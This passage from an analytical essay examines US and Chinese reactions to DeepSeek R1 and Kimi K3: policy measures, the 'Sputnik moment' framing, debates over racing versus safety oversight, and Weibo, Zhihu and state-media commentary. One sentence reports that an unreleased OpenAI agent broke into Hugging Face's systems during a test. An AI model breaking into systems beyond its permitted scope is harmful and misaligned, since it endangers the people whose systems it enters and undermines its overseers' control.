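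Fist's most practical idea was an early-warning team of experts, perhaps at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who would test foreign models and predict what the next ones could do. DeepSeek had published its research, yet US officials were surprised and at first had only the company's own account of its models. The government would need reliable measurements whether China was ahead or behind, so the case for such a team doesn't depend on whether R1 was a Sputnik moment.

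The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was more alarmed. Its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published eight days after the hearing, called the company a profound threat to national security. It said that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, censored answers to suit the Party and had very probably copied American models. It also said that DeepSeek relied on Nvidia chips, and it recommended broader export controls and better enforcement. If DeepSeek owed its success to American chips and copied answers, that would be a reason to tighten the controls, but it would also make R1 weaker evidence that China had overtaken America.

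### What did the alarm change?

Much of what looks like a response to DeepSeek, including the chip controls and Stargate, began before the alarm. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 and signed his own on 23 January. The law firm Mintz (2025) explained on 24 January, two days before Andreessen's post, that the new order gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They published it on 23 July, one day after the deadline.

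The AI Action Plan opens by comparing the AI race with the space race and does not mention DeepSeek in its introduction. It included something for most of the camps at the April hearing: less regulation, encouragement for American open-weight models, stricter enforcement of chip controls and more computing power for researchers. It also told CAISI, which is part of NIST, to evaluate Chinese models. That instruction is close to what Fist had asked for and is probably the part of the plan most influenced by DeepSeek. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's V3.1 followed in September.

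The measures that name DeepSeek are narrower. Besides the agency bans, Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2026 to order the Pentagon to remove the company's models from its systems.

The phrase probably had little effect on policy, because people mostly attached it to policies they already favoured. Schumer said the news was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress. Sacks saw R1 as vindicating a decision Trump had made a week earlier. Thierer had raised the possibility of a "modern Sputnik moment" in testimony ten months before the hearing, when he was already arguing about how to keep America's lead. By contrast, Congress created new institutions within a year of the real Sputnik.

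### Does talk of a race weaken safety rules?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that describing AI development as a race does harm even when it leads to no new programme. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts that AI poses national security problems and asks whether deregulation would solve them.

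Abiri thinks weaker oversight would have to deliver three things, and that it fails at each. The first is a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is faster innovation, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. The third is greater security, but Abiri argues that weaker oversight would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, help more people make biological weapons later on, and eventually lead countries to deploy AGI they could not control. He says the belief in weaker oversight survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories.

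Abiri's evidence on innovation is the weakest part of his argument, since much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. Sacks answered his point about short leads in June 2026, saying, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported the remark, which followed a Trump order asking companies to share some advanced models with the government before release. Sacks and Abiri agree that the lead is short but disagree about whether a few months are worth having. A few months could matter enormously if the first country to build AGI gained a permanent advantage, but so could the safety checks it had skipped to get there.

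Appeals to an AI race with China have not always defeated regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Not everyone who believes in the race wants fewer rules. Anthropic, which had campaigned for stricter chip controls, proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

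### The reaction to Kimi K3

The arguments of January 2025 returned with the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within a day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead "gone". Sacks, who had given up the title of AI czar but co-chaired the council of science advisers on which Andreessen sat, called K3 "concerning". In posts quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal approval of new models, and wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race".

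After R1, Sacks had put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. In June 2026 he put it at six to nine months, but gave the same advice. Anthropic's approval scheme was only a proposal, so it cannot explain how Moonshot got so close, though Sacks was mainly warning about what might come next. Others again found support for their own causes. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy.

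The export-control argument also returned when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking US rules by using Nvidia chips to develop K3. The White House also accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The alleged method was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, reported that the White House and Congress were soon considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models. In 2025 the bans had mostly concerned DeepSeek on government devices.

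American technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, prevent dependence on a few suppliers and let more people find security flaws. They admitted that nobody can recall a model after its release, but thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers'. They asked the government to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter does not mention China.

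Many signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and Andreessen Horowitz, another signatory, had stakes in open-model companies. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three big companies missing at first, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, stood to gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google later signed, which makes that explanation less convincing for them. Anthropic was not among the more than 270 organisations that had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list.

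*Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary that reused Andreessen's phrase, argues that a ban on Chinese models would cut off American researchers without improving cybersecurity, because everyone outside the United States could still download the models. It cites an incident from the same month, when an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, in its defence. Chatham House, a British think tank, judged in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) that what a model had done was more important news that week than the quarrel between Washington and Beijing over whose models to use.

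## How did Chinese media, Weibo and Zhihu respond?

Most of the Chinese reaction was to DeepSeek itself, and much of it came before Andreessen's post. He made the Sputnik comparison on Sunday afternoon in California, which was 6.16 on Monday morning in China. DeepSeek had already been a leading topic all weekend on Weibo, a microblog much like X. State media answered the comparison mostly in February and in English.

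### Guoyun

The word guoyun (国运), "national destiny" or "national fortune", caught on in China. The freelance writer Afra wrote in *DeepSeek and Destiny* that it comes from an old cosmology in which the fate of the state followed the heavens and the rise and fall of dynasties. She associated the word with costume dramas about imperial China, but officials also use it, without the astrology. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told a meeting of Chinese scientists that "reform concerns national destiny" and that science and technology needed constant reform most of all.

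Afra traces the talk of guoyun around DeepSeek to Feng Ji, co-founder of Game Science, the studio behind the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. Gulf News' *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek’s feat, gloat about US chip curbs* translates the main line of his Weibo post as "DeepSeek may be a technology achievement that can change a nation's fortune." Feng added that he felt lucky and happy, and that the breakthrough came from "a pure Chinese company". Afra's translation and the one in *DeepSeek: The View from China* (Schneider, Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) omit the "may", which makes Feng sound surer than he was.

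Other businesspeople and the press soon joined in. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, described DeepSeek as part of a Chinese team of AI "Avengers" that would take on the United States. Some people took the idea of destiny more literally. Users asked DeepSeek to tell their fortunes from their birth dates, and feng shui masters travelled to the ancestral home of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to study the site.

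There were doubts from the start, including a headline, quoted by Afra, about whether DeepSeek could "really change the nation's destiny". On 28 January, the eve of the Lunar New Year, a modest reply to the guoyun talk spread widely under Liang's name. It described DeepSeek as standing on the shoulders of giants and adding "a few more screws" to China's language models. Afra says the reply was fake and that Liang had stayed silent, though she doesn't explain how anyone established this. She thinks people liked the reply because it had the humility they wanted from Chinese engineers.

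Afra attributes the appeal of guoyun partly to the pandemic. She argues that after years of lockdowns, people wanted a story in which their hardships led to something good. She also points to China's long reputation for copying foreign technology, which makes it satisfying to see foreigners use Chinese code. Her evidence is mostly personal, and a reader living in China commented that they had seen very little of this new optimism outside tech circles.

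Guoyun is nearly the opposite of a Sputnik moment, because Feng was celebrating his own country's luck rather than warning about a rival's success, and he didn't ask for anything to be done.

### What people wrote on Weibo and Zhihu

The hashtag "DeepSeek" topped Weibo's trending topics that weekend with 110 million views, according to Dao Insights' *What do Chinese netizens say about DeepSeek, the “ChatGPT killer” AI?*. Liang's trip home to Guangdong for the New Year came fourth, with 42 million, and the number of new graduates on his team came ninth, with 29 million. Many commenters were proud of the young developers, and some hoped they would break "American hegemony" in AI. Others thought the key to DeepSeek's success still came from Silicon Valley. A few found it suspicious that a company with ties to a hedge fund had set off a boom just before the Chinese stock market closed for the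 holiday.

Part of the excitement came from using DeepSeek and had little to do with the United States. Gulf News reported that people in mainland China have limited access to foreign AI tools, so DeepSeek was many users' first experience of a model this good. They shared stories and essays it wrote, and some called it a therapist or a close friend. Americans had reacted to ChatGPT in much the same way two years earlier.

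Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the state-backed newspaper Global Times, was one of the best-known people to comment. He wrote on Weibo on 28 January that DeepSeek had weakened the belief that nobody could beat the United States in advanced technology. He also saw an "explosive question mark" hanging over the American way of developing technology, which relies on enormous investment. He did not claim in the quoted passages that China had caught up.

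Another Weibo user went further and wrote that the fall in American shares showed the chip controls "have failed completely". Share prices are poor evidence for this, because investors were mostly worried about future demand for chips. Hu and others also shared an answer from DeepSeek's model about the fall in Nvidia's shares. The answer listed six causes, including interest rates and Nvidia's high valuation, and concluded that the fall had "nothing to do with DeepSeek".

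These posts cannot show what most Chinese people thought. A topic's view count doesn't measure how many people agreed with it, or even how many different people saw it. Weibo also removes posts that break government rules, and users censor themselves. *Electoral Spectators* (2025), a study of 14,606 posts and 379,725 comments about the 2024 US presidential election, found that Weibo was substantially more anti-American than Rednote, another Chinese platform. It describes this as consistent with exposure to narratives the state had selected. Gloating about America on Weibo may therefore reflect the platform as much as Chinese opinion.

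Official accounts do not necessarily get the most attention on Weibo, however. Bei Zhang's *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (2025) analysed 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics, using software to sort them by topic and a word list to detect emotions. Institutions mostly wrote about complying with rules, while ordinary users wrote with satire, outrage and anxiety about matters such as plagiarism and misinformation. Zhang reports that posts raising questions of justice or human survival got up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with policy.

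That 7.3-fold difference may come partly from who was posting rather than what they wrote. Gold V accounts, which belong to verified individuals with large audiences, averaged 117.95 likes per post, while Blue V accounts, which belong to verified organisations, averaged 16.09, also a ratio of 7.3. The study also provides little evidence about DeepSeek, because it covers August 2023 to January 2025 and at most 12 days of that period, or about 2%, fall after R1's release.

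Zhihu is a question-and-answer site, like Quora, where people often write long answers about technical or professional subjects. It shows better than Weibo how engineers judged DeepSeek, but its users choose which questions to answer, and the same censorship laws apply. It also has crude politics, and *Diversity, Rationality, and the Diffusion of Online Populism* used Zhihu discussions to study how populist arguments spread.

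*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that some engineers on Zhihu who cheered DeepSeek also noted that it still depended on CUDA. CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips, includes a large collection of ready-made routines for the calculations AI models need, so a company switching to another maker's chips has to replace or rewrite much of its code. A Chinese laboratory could therefore design an excellent model and still depend on an American supplier.

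People in the Chinese AI industry were similarly cautious at a closed meeting on 26 January, before Andreessen posted. Shixiang, a venture capital firm, invited dozens of researchers, investors and others, and Schneider and colleagues translated the summary of the meeting. It put China three to nine months behind the United States, close to the estimates Fist and Amodei gave later. Outsiders had previously assumed a gap of two years. The summary says catching up is much cheaper than leading, because a follower needs only about a tenth of the computing power and avoids paying for failed experiments. It credits Huawei with progress in replacing the most common CUDA routines, but says developers had not yet moved to DeepSeek in large numbers because leading closed models were better at following coding instructions.

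One remark in the summary comes close to treating R1 as a Sputnik moment. According to that remark, the episode was really about "America realizing China's capabilities and efficiency" rather than computing power. The participants thought R1 had changed what Americans believed more than what was technically possible.

### Official commentary in Chinese

One of the earliest official comments came from Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province. On 28 January, while most of the country was on holiday, the publicity department of the province's Communist Party committee published a commentary on its WeChat blog. Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025) translates it in full. The writers criticised people who declare China "light-years ahead" after one breakthrough and "decades behind" after a foreign one. They argued that no country leads in every technology, saw DeepSeek's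 openness as its greatest strength, and wanted readers to look beyond a "narrow, competitive mindset".

The commentary was still patriotic, arguing that American restrictions could not stop China's progress. It also served local interests, ending with a promotion of Zhejiang as a home for new industries. Its account of the technology was poor. It gave the cost of training V3 as the cost of R1, and it claimed that DeepSeek sorts data into categories before feeding it to the model, while OpenAI floods its model with data. The claim about sorting may be a garbled description of V3's "mixture of experts" design.

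Other Chinese headlines were less restrained. Daily Economic News reported that Silicon Valley was shocked and quoted AI experts as saying that China "Has Caught Up with the U.S.!" Schneider and colleagues noticed that national pride grew particularly after English-language reports had praised DeepSeek. Western astonishment thus became part of the story in China, though people there could tell it without Andreessen's phrase.

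Xinhua, the state news agency, made stronger claims than most. Liu and Widder describe a 14 February article that celebrated R1 as having come out of nowhere (héng kōng chū shì, 横空出世) and said China was leading and the United States following. R1's test scores do not support the claim that China was ahead. Two weeks later, Xinhua wrote that Chinese companies had broken through a "technology blockade" and now contributed to open-source software instead of just benefiting from it. In March it accused the United States of trying to strangle Chinese industry and said that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that export controls could hold back Chinese AI.

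Xinhua was right that the controls had not stopped a Chinese company from building a model about as good as o1. But "blockade" is the wrong word for rules that let Nvidia sell China a chip it had designed to comply with them.

### The official answer to "Sputnik"

English-language state media were more inclined to reject the comparison. CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, discussed it on 9 February in *Is DeepSeek America's 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025). Its guest Angela Li, who chairs the LSE China Development Forum, called such comparisons overly simplistic because supply chains and technology now tie the United States and China together. This is a fair objection, and Andreessen made a similar point about trade a year later.

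China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, published a longer reply two days after CGTN's. Zhou Shuchun (2025), in *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, quoted an answer about the comparison from DeepSeek's own model. The answer described China as having risen from a "follower" to a "parallel runner", and even a leader in some areas of AI, but contained a warning against "label-based narratives". Zhou, who works at the newspaper's research institute, regarded the model's output as a synthesis of what people were writing online, so he saw the answer as a sign of "measured confidence" in Chinese public discussion.

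A chatbot's answer is weak evidence for that, because it depends on the wording of the question and the model's training, and Chinese developers have to follow rules about political content. Zhou borrowed his best argument from an unnamed Chinese economist, who said that DeepSeek showed open-source models surpassing closed ones rather than China surpassing the United States. LeCun had made nearly the same argument two weeks earlier. Zhou's own comments were less measured. He allowed that people who used the Sputnik label might mean no harm, but he also called China's rise "unstoppable" and attempts to contain it futile.

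By July 2026, state media were promoting "DeepSeek Moment" as an alternative to the Sputnik comparison. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), an article on the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, attributes the comparison to Western analysts with a "Cold War mentality". It argues that the comparison turns any Chinese advance into a threat and so justifies confrontation. It defines "DeepSeek Moment" as a label for transformative and inexpensive Chinese breakthroughs, and traces the spirit behind them to thousands of years of Chinese thought about harmony and shared benefit.

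The objection to "Sputnik" has some merit, since American politicians did use DeepSeek to argue for tighter controls, but the alternative is less convincing. People's Daily Online contrasts China's civilian and cooperative research with the military rivalry of the Cold War, yet its opening list of Chinese breakthroughs includes hypersonic systems, which have obvious military uses. Most of the statements by Xi that it quotes date from 2022 and 2023, before R1 existed. Western writers had also adopted "DeepSeek moment", often to mean another alarming surprise from China. Moonshot released Kimi K3 three days after the People's Daily Online article appeared, and people in Silicon Valley were soon asking whether it was a "DeepSeek moment".

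The Beijing Cultural Review commentary in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* contrasts AI development driven by American technology investors with DeepSeek's approach, which its editors call "human-centered". The editors are concerned with who controls AI and who benefits from it, as well as which country is ahead. DeepSeek's open weights give their argument some concrete support, though American companies publish open weights too.

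Chinese state media therefore did not reject everything that people read into Andreessen's post. Zhou warned foreign readers against labels on 11 February, and three days later Xinhua told Chinese readers that China was in the lead. The audience probably explains some of the difference, although the Zhejiang commentary, written in Chinese, was also cautious. "Sputnik" also has a drawback for Beijing because it compares China to the Soviet Union, a military threat that eventually lost. Chinese writers can use guoyun and "DeepSeek Moment" to celebrate the same success without that history.

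### Does talk of a race create the race?

Liu and Widder's *AI is Discursive, AI is Material* (2026) compares four groups of texts from the months after R1's release: US government documents, articles from Xinhua's website, and discussions on Reddit and Zhihu. It examines how each group connects physical things, such as chips and data centres, with political stories about sovereignty, scale and openness, and summarises the dominant view in each.

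They found four views of the Nvidia chips behind R1. US officials saw a chokepoint with leaks they wanted to close, while Xinhua saw a failed blockade. Zhihu users saw a reminder that China still depended on CUDA. Reddit users were most interested in Nvidia's share price, after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Summaries of dominant views can hide a lot of disagreement, and neither Zhihu nor Reddit represents its country's public.

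Liu and Widder conclude more broadly that the AI race "is not a fact that the commentary describes", because claims about a race justify spending and restrictions whose effects people then cite as proof of the race. Their best example is export controls, which led to the H800. DeepSeek did well with it, and US officials used that success to argue for more controls.

This loop is real, but it doesn't show that talk alone keeps the race going. R1 matched o1 on several tests regardless of what anyone called it, and DeepSeek would have had commercial reasons to compete with OpenAI even if no politician had mentioned a race. Liu and Widder see a similar loop in data centres: people fund them because they believe in ever more computing power, and the data centres then seem to confirm that belief. But participants at the Shixiang meeting also expected demand for computing power to stay strong for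 a technical reason, that companies at the frontier have to pay for many experiments that fail.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of the thesis, in which beliefs about who is ahead influence policy. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that since 2017 Beijing has moved back and forth between control and growth as its view of China's relative technological strength and economic position has changed. Such beliefs can still be accurate, in which case the government is responding to a real gap rather than inventing one.

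Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that most Chinese developers, with exceptions such as Liang, talk less about AGI than American ones do and compete more on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Government policy and shortages encourage this. The finding supports Liu and Widder's doubts about asking simply "who is winning?", though Brookings still describes AI development as a set of races. Since US controls cause some of the shortages, the finding also provides a second example of Liu and Widder's loop.

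The views Liu and Widder report don't establish their further claim that technology enthusiasts in both countries know the race isn't simply a fact. Reddit users who worry about Nvidia's shares may still believe in the race, and an engineer who regrets China's dependence on CUDA may want China to win it.

A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, described more directly how belief in a race can sustain it. In a September 2026 blog post, translated by Irene Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he wrote that he expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year. He kept working because other companies would build such systems even if he stopped, and wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone. His reasoning fits Liu and Widder's thesis, since each competitor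 continues because the others do. But he was thinking of rival companies, and feared that a few of them would control AI, whichever country they came from.
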